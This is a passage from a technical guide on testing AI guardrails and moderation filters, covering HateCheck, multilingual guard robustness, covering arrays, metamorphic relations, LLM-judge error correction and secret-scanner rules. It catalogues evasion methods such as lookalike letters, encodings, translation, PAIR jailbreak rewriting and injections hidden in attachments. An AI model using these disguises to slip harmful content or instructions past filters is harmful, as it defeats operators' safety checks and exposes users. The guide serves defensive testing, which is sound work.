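Perspective's overall accuracy of 76.6% doesn't show that it blocked 96% of the negated statements. SiftNinja did well on harmless text mainly because it allowed almost everything. These scores are from the winter of 2020–21, and Perspective's also depend on the researchers' choice to block anything it scored at 50% or more, so the suite's design is now more useful than the scores.

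*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. It also adapted the misspelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin script. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), the multilingual suite has 36,582 cases.

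Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five let through too much hate that was insinuated without slurs, which only one of HateCheck's 29 tests had covered. They also blocked too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate, two of the weaknesses HateCheck had found. Two more recent papers each study one kind of input in more depth. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on hostility that complies with a policy's literal wording, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

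### The ways a message can arrive

The shop's developer also has to list the forms in which each kind of content can reach the filters. Suppose the shop now serves eight languages, and the developer writes down five dimensions:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Policy category | hate speech, threats, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, weapons, drugs, fraud, malware, other customers' data, overriding the shop's rules, triggering an unauthorised action | 12 |
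| Language | Arabic, English, French, German, Polish, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese | 8 |
| Encoding | plain text, base64, URL encoding, HTML character codes, lookalike letters, invisible characters | 6 |
| Carrier | chat message, help article, order record, PDF attachment, reply from another program | 5 |
| Position | start, middle, end, across the boundary between two scanned segments | 4 |

The carrier covers the channel an input arrives through and its file format. The input's length and the number of turns in the conversation are also worth recording. When Kang and colleagues compared single messages with conversations, 12 of 14 filters scored higher on conversations for code, and 13 of 14 did for cybersecurity. A filter tested on only one of the two could therefore do noticeably better or worse on the other.

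A single row for language may not be enough either. A filter that checks an agent's tool calls reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes next, and these can be in different languages. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left every other byte unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same. They ran 19 filters on 1,220 agent steps. They also changed only the spacing of the English requests to see how often verdicts changed by chance.

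Translation changed up to 12.1% of a filter's verdicts. Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), translation changed more verdicts than the spacing test did, by margins ranging from 1.5 percentage points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to over-block, by up to 5.0 points. Every significant increase in misses, up to 7.4 points, came from a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The most capable commercial models hardly changed their verdicts. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability came from ignoring the request and isn't evidence of how well it reads Amharic.

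The language of the policy also affects accuracy. *UbuntuGuard* tested filters that read a written policy along with each conversation. The largest, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, had an F1 of 95 out of 100 when the policy and conversation were both in English, 81 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 52 when both were. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes such drops to training that never exercised the filter's decision boundary in those languages, rather than to an inability to reason in them.

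Tests of the models' own refusals show a different pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations, 16 of them versions of xAI's Grok, failed most often in English.

To separate the possible causes, they modelled the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

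P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's general safety, θ, adjusted by δ for how it does in that language. The second is the difficulty of the prompt, β, plus the overall difficulty of the language, γ, plus τ, the extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that particular language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

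The term τ matters most for planning tests. Even after the model adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. If filters behave similarly, a tester who tries every category in English but only a few standard prompts in each other language will miss these cases, because they occur only with particular combinations of prompt and language.

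### Covering every pair

The shop's five dimensions give 12 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 11,520 combinations. Adding three lengths and three turn counts would raise that to 103,680. A script can produce them all, but people would have to check many of the translations and verdicts.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value appear at least once with every value of every other dimension, so at least one probe is in Turkish and base64, at least one is in Turkish and inside a PDF, and so on. There are 470 such pairs, and each probe covers ten of them. At least 96 probes are necessary, because the two largest dimensions, category and language, form 12 × 8 = 96 pairs, and each probe covers only one of those.

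In this case 96 are also enough. Number the values of each dimension from zero, and write one probe for each category c and language l. Then choose the other three values by taking remainders:

- encoding: the remainder of (c + l) ÷ 6
- carrier: the remainder of (c + 2l) ÷ 5
- position: the remainder of (h + l) ÷ 4, where h is half of c, rounded down

For category 7 and language 3, this gives encoding 4, carrier 3 and position 2. Over the 96 probes, all 470 pairs occur.

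A table of this kind is called a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a dimension, and any t columns contain every combination of their values at least once. In pairwise testing, t is 2. Testers normally build the array with a program, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS and PICT among the available tools. The tester should tell the program which combinations cannot occur, such as Latin lookalike letters in a message written in Arabic, because deleting the rows that contain them afterwards could remove the only test of some other pair.

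Pairwise testing assumes that a failure depends on at most two particular values, which is often true of conventional software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that 67% of failures in one NASA database system depended on only one value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in the systems studied depended on more than six values, and NIST (2016) reported that this was still true of every failure its researchers and others had found. But Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

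There is less evidence for the low-order pattern in learned systems. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a method for testing neural networks, describes it as an assumption behind this kind of testing. A conventional program with a fault in how it handles two values usually fails whenever they occur together, but a classifier's verdict can also depend on wording, so it may block one threat in Turkish and allow another. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, a few long instructions caused most of the changed verdicts. Translating one of them into Turkish raised the share of steps that a filter blocked from 12% to 92%. Each row of the array therefore needs several differently worded probes. Röttger and colleagues used between 30 and 189 cases for each behaviour. With 20 wordings per row, the shop would need 1,920 probes.

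Including harmless look-alikes can also raise the minimum number of probes. The developer could add "harmful or harmless" as a sixth dimension with two values, and the minimum would still be 96. But the suite might then include a Turkish threat and no harmless Turkish message that resembles a threat. Splitting each category into a harmful and a harmless version makes 24 categories and guarantees that both versions appear in every language, but it takes at least 192 probes. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, likewise points out that an array's guarantees depend on how the tester divides the dimensions. The harmless probes need the unusual encodings too, since a filter that blocked all base64 would pass every harmful base64 test.

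Covering every three-way combination takes at least 12 × 8 × 6 = 576 probes, six times as many as a pairwise suite of 96, which can contain at most 960 of the 3,040 three-way combinations. The extra probes are worth running where three dimensions pass through the same processing steps and a miss would be serious. Suppose the shop decodes base64 and then translates foreign text before scoring it, but runs these two steps in the wrong order for help articles. The filter still handles Turkish articles in plain text, English articles in base64 and Turkish chat messages in base64. But a Turkish article in base64 is still in Turkish when it is scored, so it gets through.

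A compromise that needs fewer tests is to run all 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 combinations of language, encoding and carrier, and spread the categories and positions across them so that every remaining pair of values also occurs. Picking combinations at random is a poor substitute. For ten dimensions with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues covered every three-way combination with 151 tests, while random selection needed more than 900.

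### Deriving tests from published safety claims

A policy states what the operator wants, while a developer's documentation states what the product already does, and testers can check those statements too. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, did so with a framework named LEST. They applied it to the system cards (safety reports published with a model) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. LEST tests whether models refuse and does not test filters, but most of its steps would suit a filter as well:

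1. Software extracts candidate statements from the system cards, and three people decide which ones make a claim about the model. Of 178 candidates, 56 were safety claims.
2. The same people decide which claims a prompt could support or contradict, and 29 qualified. They excluded claims about a guardrail in isolation, because someone who can only send prompts to the model cannot observe it separately. A developer with direct access to the filter could test those.
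3. They match the claims to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, from which they had chosen 97 as seeds. Only 17 of the 29 claims had a matching prompt. For 11 of the 29, complying with a harmful request would count as evidence against the claim, and nine of those 11 had a match.
4. A fuzzer applies seven input mutations to the seeds, and automatic checks discard variants that are ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the original meaning or almost identical to it. After a further selection, 1,836 remained.
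5. Both models receive the seeds and the variants. Three automated judges flag each case in which a model refused the seed but complied with the variant.
6. People review every flagged case and trace the confirmed ones back to the claims.

The table shows the seven mutations on harmless sentences, with the number of cases that the judges flagged and that people confirmed.

| Mutation | Example of the change | Flagged | Confirmed |
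|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a near-synonym | "a broken kettle" → "a damaged kettle" | 50 | 4 |
| Insert an adjective or adverb | "return a kettle" → "quickly return a kettle" | 32 | 3 |
| Delete an adjective or adverb | "a broken kettle" → "a kettle" | 33 | 1 |
| First person to third | "can I return it" → "can a person return it" | 1 | 0 |
| Third person to first | "can someone return it" → "can I return it" | 1 | 0 |
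| Paraphrase | "return a kettle" → "send a kettle back" | 95 | 8 |
| Swap one identity for another | "a Hindu wedding" → "a Jewish wedding" | 100 | 3 |

Both models refused more than 95% of the seeds. The judges flagged 312 variants, but people confirmed only 19, because in most of the others the variant had lost its harmful intent or the reply gave no real help. Those 19 variants contradicted six of the nine claims that LEST could test in this way.

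That last figure depends on how loosely one matches prompts to claims. One claim included the statement that the model's cautious answers on a bias benchmark were not stereotyped. Moshood and colleagues counted this claim as contradicted when the model listed slurs on request, which is a different situation. Their agreement on when a refusal was the right test was only moderate (0.457 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The finding that 12 of the 29 testable claims had no matching prompt is more useful for planning tests, since a large benchmark on the right general topic had left them untested.

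All seven mutations change only the English wording, so a tester who adapted LEST to a filter would have to add mutations that change the language, encoding, carrier and position.

### Listing a space that has no end

One objection to writing down the inputs is that nobody can list everything a stranger might send. People can word a threat in endless ways, and new slang and file formats keep appearing. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test suite, where a good score on one test shows that a filter lacks a particular weakness but not that it is strong in general.

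A list is still useful because it shows what was left out. *UbuntuGuard* set out to cover 11 African languages but dropped Tumbuka because the machine translations were so poor, and a reader can see that Tumbuka was not tested. LEST reports a claim with no matching prompt as "not covered" and a claim that survived its tests as "no counterexample observed". The shop's score of thirty out of thirty did not separate what had passed from what was never tested.

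A table of input dimensions reveals gaps only in the dimensions someone has thought to include. As far as Demirkiran and Ernstberger knew, nobody before them had measured whether the language of the user's request affects filters for agents. A test plan that left out language would not have shown that those tests were missing. Interviews like those behind HateCheck, customer complaints and past incidents can reveal missing dimensions. When a failure doesn't fit anywhere on the list, the tester should add a new value or dimension for it.

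A full list can also make a filter seem better tested than it is if the probes are easy. *M³-Test* therefore evaluates a reduced test suite by how many of the complete set's failures it still exposes, rather than by how many input combinations it covers. The shop's developer could do the same on a small scale by running all 240 combinations of language, encoding and carrier once, then checking how many of the failures a pairwise selection would have caught.

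## Deciding whether a generated input exposes a real failure

A script can turn the shop's table of dimensions into thousands of probes overnight. Suppose it alters harmful messages that the classifier blocks, each in many ways, and the classifier allows several hundred of the altered versions. Some of these are misses. In others the alteration removed the harm, so allowing them was correct, and a few may be too garbled for the shop's assistant to act on.

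Before reporting an altered probe x′ as a failure, the tester therefore has to establish three things:

real miss = (the filter allows x′) **and** (x′ is still harmful) **and** (the model can still understand x′).

The log records only the first. The other two make a large difference. When Moshood and colleagues reviewed the 312 failures that automatic judges had flagged in LEST, they confirmed only 19.

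The third condition depends on the model behind the filter, since one model may decode a string that another treats as noise. The tester can check it by sending the probe to a test copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. For an injection, a safer probe keeps the disguise but replaces the harmful order with a harmless one, such as ending the reply with a particular word. If the word appears, the model decoded the order. If it does not, the result is unclear, because the model may have decoded the order but not followed it. A refusal that describes the request also shows that the model decoded it, and the filter still missed a harmful message even though the model refused it.

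### Relations that keep or flip the verdict

People cannot label every variant, so testers rely mainly on metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a verdict should respond when the input changes. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and two colleagues and illustrates it with squaring. Someone who does not know the square of a large number still knows that its negative must have the same square.

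Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs of the system f must stand in the relation Rₒ. A test fails when the first part is true and the second is false. For a filter F and two inputs, the most useful relations have one of two forms:

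- **Preserve the verdict:** x′ means the same as x ⇒ F(x′) = F(x).
- **Flip the verdict:** x is harmful, and x′ is x edited to be harmless ⇒ F(x′) ≠ F(x).

For example, changing "give me another customer's address" to "give me the address on my account" should flip the verdict. A test suite needs both relations that flip the verdict and relations that preserve it, because a filter that blocks everything or allows everything satisfies every preserving relation.

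Relations can be exact when they concern numbers. If the shop's policy sends a refund of a dollars to staff, it must also send any larger refund b:

P(a) = staff and b > a ⇒ P(b) = staff.

A script can confirm that b is larger than a, so any violation is a real fault. Relations about meaning lack this certainty.

A relation should also apply to the right output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "good" to "excellent" in a film review, which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. A numerical score, however, might reasonably rise after the same change. For the shop's classifier, a translation violates the relation only if it lowers the score below the blocking threshold of 0.8, but a fall from 0.97 to 0.90 is still useful feedback for a fuzzer.

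When two verdicts break a preserving relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by starting from messages that people have labelled harmful and the filter has blocked. If the filter then allows an altered version that is still harmful, the "allow" verdict is the wrong one.

### Eleven relations from real disguises

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its relations on the ways people were already disguising messages. The team drew 2,000 messages at random from public collections of tweets, spam texts, shopping comments and Chinese online abuse. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic, and 121 of those deliberately disguised. The most common disguise, found in 36.4% of the 121, was replacing a word with one that sounds like it. The team turned its findings into eleven relations, each requiring a filter to keep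 blocking a toxic message after it is disguised in a particular way. Some relations had little evidence behind them. For example, only one of the disguised messages (0.8%) merged two letters into one that looks similar.

The team tested three commercial filters: Google's Perspective and the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei. For each filter, they kept only the toxic messages it already flagged and altered the words most typical of toxic text. They then calculated

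error-finding rate = altered messages that the filter allowed ÷ altered messages generated.

The table gives the rates for abusive language as percentages, with harmless examples of each change. The last two columns are for a research model before and after retraining.

| Change | Example | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letter | weather → weαther | 19.4 | 28.0 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 0.0 |
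| Letter split in two | weather → vveather | 30.9 | 16.3 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 1.4 |
| Added symbol | weather → wea*ther | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 56.1 | 2.5 |
| Added letter | weather → weaather | 72.7 | 12.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 2.5 |
| Masked letter | weather → w*ather | 50.8 | 19.8 | 50.3 | 43.9 | 2.5 |
| Swapped letters | weather → waether | 64.3 | 10.2 | 54.8 | 45.6 | 3.0 |
| Another language | weather → tiempo | 57.7 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 5.9 |
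| Similar sound | weather → whether | 73.4 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| First letters only | bad weather → bw | 83.9 | 22.7 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 2.2 |
| Added space | weather → wea ther | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 2.0 |
| Harmless text around it | (a toxic sentence inside ordinary ones) | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The table omits merged letters, which caused no errors. It lists added symbols and added letters separately, although they belong to one relation. Google's service received a different set of messages than the other two did, so the columns can't be used to rank the companies.

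Across all types of content, the paper reports rates of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. The highest rates for Baidu and Huawei are for spam, though the detailed results give Baidu's as 52.2%, not 51%.

To check that the altered messages were still toxic, two annotators rated 1,100 of them, 100 for each relation. They saw each message without its original beside it. Their ratings averaged 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism, so most of the messages had probably kept their meaning.

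However, the paper doesn't break these averages down by relation, which leaves some doubt about the highest error rates. In the detailed results, all three filters did worst when the software reduced the key words to their first letters. People do use abbreviations, which made up 15.7% of the disguises in the original sample. But a reader may not be able to guess what an unfamiliar one stands for, and a filter isn't wrong to allow letters that have no meaning to the reader.

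The retraining result needs similar care. The researchers trained a version of BERT, an early language model, to detect abuse. They then added 300 altered messages that had fooled it to the training data, labelled as toxic, and retrained it. Its error rates on the individual relations ranged from 12.0% to 76.2% before retraining and from 0% to 5.9% after. Its accuracy on the original test messages barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

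The team retrained its own model because it could not retrain the commercial filters. It also tested the model on the same kinds of change used in retraining, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of disguise. All 300 added messages were toxic, so the model may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. The test messages had no added disguises, so they would not have revealed this. A suite with flipping relations could check for it by disguising harmless messages in the same ways.

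### What later work has added

The same group soon applied the method to text inside pictures. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,000 images from social media and found 240 that were toxic and deliberately disguised, nearly half of them by scribbling over the text. The group derived 21 relations, such as mirroring or blurring the picture, and tested five commercial services, with error-finding rates of up to 100%. Retraining a research model reduced its error-finding rate from 100% to 6%.

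Zheng and colleagues found that research in this area grew rapidly after 2024. Researchers now apply relations to chatbots that look up documents, to long conversations and to agents. They also use language models to propose relations and write the code that alters the inputs, tasks that used to make up much of the manual work.

The largest measurement of how often such tests raise false alarms comes from LLMORPH, a tool that applies relations to language models. To build it, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using tasks such as answering questions about a passage and rating its sentiment. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations.

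Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe a typical violation in *LLMORPH*. They gave GPT-4o a passage saying that glaciers form in areas called cirques, and asked which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't say, and the model correctly answered "unknown". When their tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

The researchers also read 967 of the violations in the main study and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so someone who uses only a few relations could see a rate far from the average.

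The most common cause of false alarms was altering the input too much or too little. In one misspelling test, "capital" became "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Other false alarms occurred when the software comparing the two answers treated differently worded replies as different even though they meant the same thing. This should be rare with filters, whose verdicts are usually just "allow" or "block". In the study's one task with three fixed labels, the comparison caused no false alarms.

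Rerunning a failed test does not show whether the failure is a false alarm. The researchers reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. These false alarms can recur because each run uses the same garbled input.

Because the datasets already had correct answers, Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with ordinary labelled testing. In about 11% of cases, the relation failed even though the model had answered the original input correctly. A labelled test of the original input would have missed these potential faults, although some will be false alarms. In about 27% of cases, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong, usually because the model made a similar mistake both times. The shop's developer therefore needs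 labelled probes as well as relations.

None of the four tasks was content moderation and all the models are now old, so the 18% does not predict how often a current filter would fail. The false-alarm figures are more relevant because they depend largely on the alterations, and they were similar for all three models. Hermes 2 made the more complex alterations, and a stronger model would probably distort fewer inputs.

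Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system. With so few, a person can read a sample of the failures from each one.

### Choosing a judge

A person or a program still has to decide whether a variant is harmful and, if the tester also looks at the model's reply, whether the model complied.

| Judge | What it can decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Whether a message or reply is harmful | Slow, and they disagree about borderline cases |
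| Language model | The same, for thousands of cases | Unusual text can mislead it |
| Keyword matching | Whether a reply contains a stock refusal phrase | Overlooks refusals in other words |
| Running the action in a sandbox | Whether a forbidden action took place | Cannot judge harmful text |

Running the input in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where actions do no damage, is the clearest way to tell whether it causes a real failure. For instance, testers can check whether the shop's test copy of the payment system recorded a $5,000 refund. A single run without a refund proves little, though, because a language model may act differently the next time.

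Keyword matching takes the least compute, but it can give very different results from a language-model judge. In *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) removed a filter of nine patterns from in front of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to see how many harmful prompts the model would refuse unaided. Keyword matching counted none of the prompts as blocked in 1,430 runs, while a language-model judge counted between 56% and 100% as blocked, depending on the type of attack.

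The two results cover different prompts. The 0% is for 45 handwritten probes and their paraphrases. The 56–100% is for 125 runs of prompts produced by PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another. Maiorano applied PAIR to only 25 of the 45 probes. Judging by their confidence intervals, the two 100% figures come from groups of only about ten and five runs.

Maiorano attributes the gap to refusals that didn't match the keyword list. That is plausible, but the study does not report both measures for the same replies, so part of the gap may exist because the model refused more of PAIR's prompts, which looked more like attacks. Gemini also wrote the variants, answered them and judged the answers, and a model may judge its own replies too leniently. The study tested only one model with 45 original probes, so its results don't establish how large the gap would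 be for other models or probes. It does show that a keyword count of zero is ambiguous, because the model may have refused in words that were not on the list.

Replacing the keyword list with a language model does not solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, compared four such judges with human labels on replies to five kinds of attack. On an even mix of harmful and harmless replies, it found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful did not help much. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote among several models is not a reliable check.

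The replies in this audit were unusually hard to judge. To save labelling time, the researchers had people read only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Easy refusals never reached the comparison, and the four judges would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. The selection also produced a striking figure of its own. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, so about 78% of the first judge's alarms were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

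False alarms also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. One of the attacks in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that looked best became the worst once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. A fuzzer has the same problem, and if it uses the judge's score to choose which variants to keep, it may be searching for the judge's mistakes instead of the filter's.

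All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, so the labels need care too. The audit's outside raters first had to pass a ten-question quiz. They scored replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of these labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Another team might count only instructions that work and get a lower harm rate from the same replies, so a test report should state which rule its raters followed.

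### Auditing a sample and correcting the rate

Suppose the shop's script generates 6,000 variants of harmful messages that the classifier normally blocks. The classifier allows 600 of them, a raw miss rate of 10%. The developer can estimate the true rate from a sample:

1. Draw 200 of the 600 allowed variants at random, and 200 of the 5,400 blocked ones. Take them from every relation, in proportion to its share of each group.
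2. Mix in some ordinary customer messages, and hide the original message and the filter's verdict from the raters.
3. Have two people decide independently whether each message breaks a written rule, and a third settle any disagreement.
4. Check on the test copy of the assistant that the model understands the variants that break a rule.
5. Count a variant as valid only if it passes both checks.

Say that 120 of the 200 allowed variants are valid, or 60%. That suggests 0.60 × 600 = 360 real misses. Of the 200 blocked variants, 180 are valid, or 90%, which suggests 0.90 × 5,400 = 4,860 correct blocks. The corrected miss rate is

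360 / (360 + 4,860) = 6.9%.

The developer needs the blocked sample because invalid variants should be left out of the denominator too. Allowing for chance in the two samples, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 8%. The uncertainty is larger if most of the variants come from a few original messages, since the classifier may treat all versions of one message alike. The blocked invalid variants are also worth reading, because any that are harmless and readable are cases of over-blocking.

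In the next, much larger batch, the classifier allows 5,000 variants. The developer uses a language model to judge them all, and the model labels 2,250 of them valid, or 45%. To check how reliable that figure is, the developer runs the same judge on the 200 allowed variants that people have already labelled. It correctly labels 102 of the 120 valid ones, a sensitivity (q₁) of 0.85, and 60 of the 80 invalid ones, a specificity (q₀) of 0.75.

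If θ is the true share of valid variants, the judge should call this share valid:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is the valid variants that it recognises, and the second is the invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.33.

So about a third of the 5,000 allowed variants are real misses, rather than the 45% that the judge reported.

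Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ as well as in p. In this example it runs from about 20% to 44%, which is wide despite the 5,000 judgements, mostly because the estimate of q₀ comes from only 80 variants. If people had labelled 200 of the new variants and found a third of them valid, the interval would have been about 27% to 40%. With a judge this inaccurate, the developer would do better to have people label a fresh sample. A judge becomes worthwhile when it is more accurate or when there are more human labels to check it against. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

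The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new batch as on the old one. In the coin-flip audit, judge accuracy changed with both the attack and the model under test, so the developer should label a new sample after adding a language or a relation, or replacing the assistant's model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises against reusing one set of labels for several models without a justification. It also recommends stating whether a published rate is raw or corrected, and reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity along with q₀ + q₁ − 1, which the correction divides by. This divisor is 0.60 in the shop's case. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on an even mix, it is only 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

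## Testing pattern rules and text normalisation

Testing the parts of a guardrail that follow fixed rules avoids much of the trouble with labels and judges. Regular expressions, text clean-up, decoders and tokenizers (programs that turn text into the numbered tokens a model reads) always return the same output for the same input, and a written rule usually specifies what that output should be. A script can therefore check each result exactly, and a single failing input proves a fault.

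### Stating a property and trying to break it

In property-based testing, the tester states something that should be true for every valid input, and software generates inputs in search of a counterexample. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal for a program f as

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

For every x in the input space X that meets the precondition pre, the property P must hold between x and the output. X is usually too large to check completely, so a generator samples inputs from it and an oracle evaluates P for each one. When a test fails, the software shrinks the input by searching for a smaller one that still fails.

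Suppose the shop's developer states that the output filter must block every reply containing a card number. The generator produces replies and numbers, and one 900-character reply gets through. Shrinking might reduce it to an underscore followed by a card number, which points to the cause. Many pattern rules require a "word boundary" before the number, but regular expressions count an underscore as part of a word, so these rules don't match.

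The property must be strong enough to exclude wrong answers. Naziri and colleagues give the example of testing whether a sorting function returns its list in order. A function that loses half the items would pass, so the tester must also check that nothing is missing.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, list kinds of property that are worth looking for in any program. Four of them suit a guardrail:

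| Kind of property | Example |
|---|---|
| Round trip | Encoding a message and then decoding it gives back the original |
| Idempotence | Cleaning a message twice gives the same result as cleaning it once |
| Invariant | Nothing a customer types can produce a reserved control token |
| Metamorphic | The filter still blocks a card number after someone puts it in brackets |

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects and found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many as the average unit test, which checks a single handwritten example. But the projects evidently had far more unit tests. According to Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, the unit tests in that study together found 1,365 of the 1,610 detected faults and the property-based tests found 467, so the shop should keep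 its thirty handwritten probes. Ravi and Coblenz also report that 76% of the faults the property-based tests found appeared within the first 20 inputs, so running the same generator for longer tends to add little.

Language models can now write many of these tests. Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent test 100 Python packages, and judged 56% of a sample of its bug reports to be valid. Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with newer models on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 136 reports, not counting bugs that other people had also reported. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the 136 and rejected three.

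### One credential in twelve contexts

A secret scanner searches source code for passwords and access keys that programmers left there by mistake. Like the shop's card-number filter, it relies mainly on regular expressions. Its developers usually test each rule on one or two invented credentials, nearly always enclosed in quotation marks.

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, varied the text around the credential instead. Despite its name, boundary-mutation testing changes the inputs and leaves the scanner alone. It has three steps:

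1. Generate fake credentials from each rule's own regular expression, so that a miss cannot be due to the wrong format.
2. Put them in twelve contexts. Ten are places where credentials turn up in practice, such as a configuration file, a web address or a list. The other two force the last character to be an underscore or a hyphen, where the rule allows one.
3. Record whether the credential's own rule fired, a different rule fired, only a general fallback for random-looking strings fired, or nothing did.

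The third step proved useful early. Mishra's first version stored each credential in a variable named SECRET, and the scanner appeared to detect everything because a generic rule matched the variable's name. This hid the failures of the rules under test until the variable was given a neutral name.

Mishra wrote the main scanner tested, which has 43 rules. The application that contains it passed all 2,054 of its tests, but those tests cover the whole application, and the scanner's own examples fill only 313 lines. Mishra analysed 24 of the rules, leaving out those that match a fixed structure or need a particular keyword nearby. In each of the ten ordinary contexts, the right rule fired for at least 99.76% of the credentials. When the credential ended in a hyphen, that figure fell to 52.33%.

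That last figure is an average over only five rules, since the others do not allow a final hyphen. All five failed at least some of the time. Two of them, for Google Cloud keys and for keys to the email service SendGrid, never fired. The fallback caught the Google Cloud keys but reported them as medium severity instead of high. It could not match strings containing a dot, so the scanner did not report the SendGrid keys.

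The share of real keys affected is much smaller. If a SendGrid key's last character is equally likely to be any of the 64 that the format allows, one key in 64 ends in a hyphen. One common type of login token can never end in a hyphen, because its last character carries only four bits of data and none of the 16 possible values is a hyphen. Mishra reports the failure rate for both hyphen-ended credentials and all credentials, and a filter's test report should do the same.

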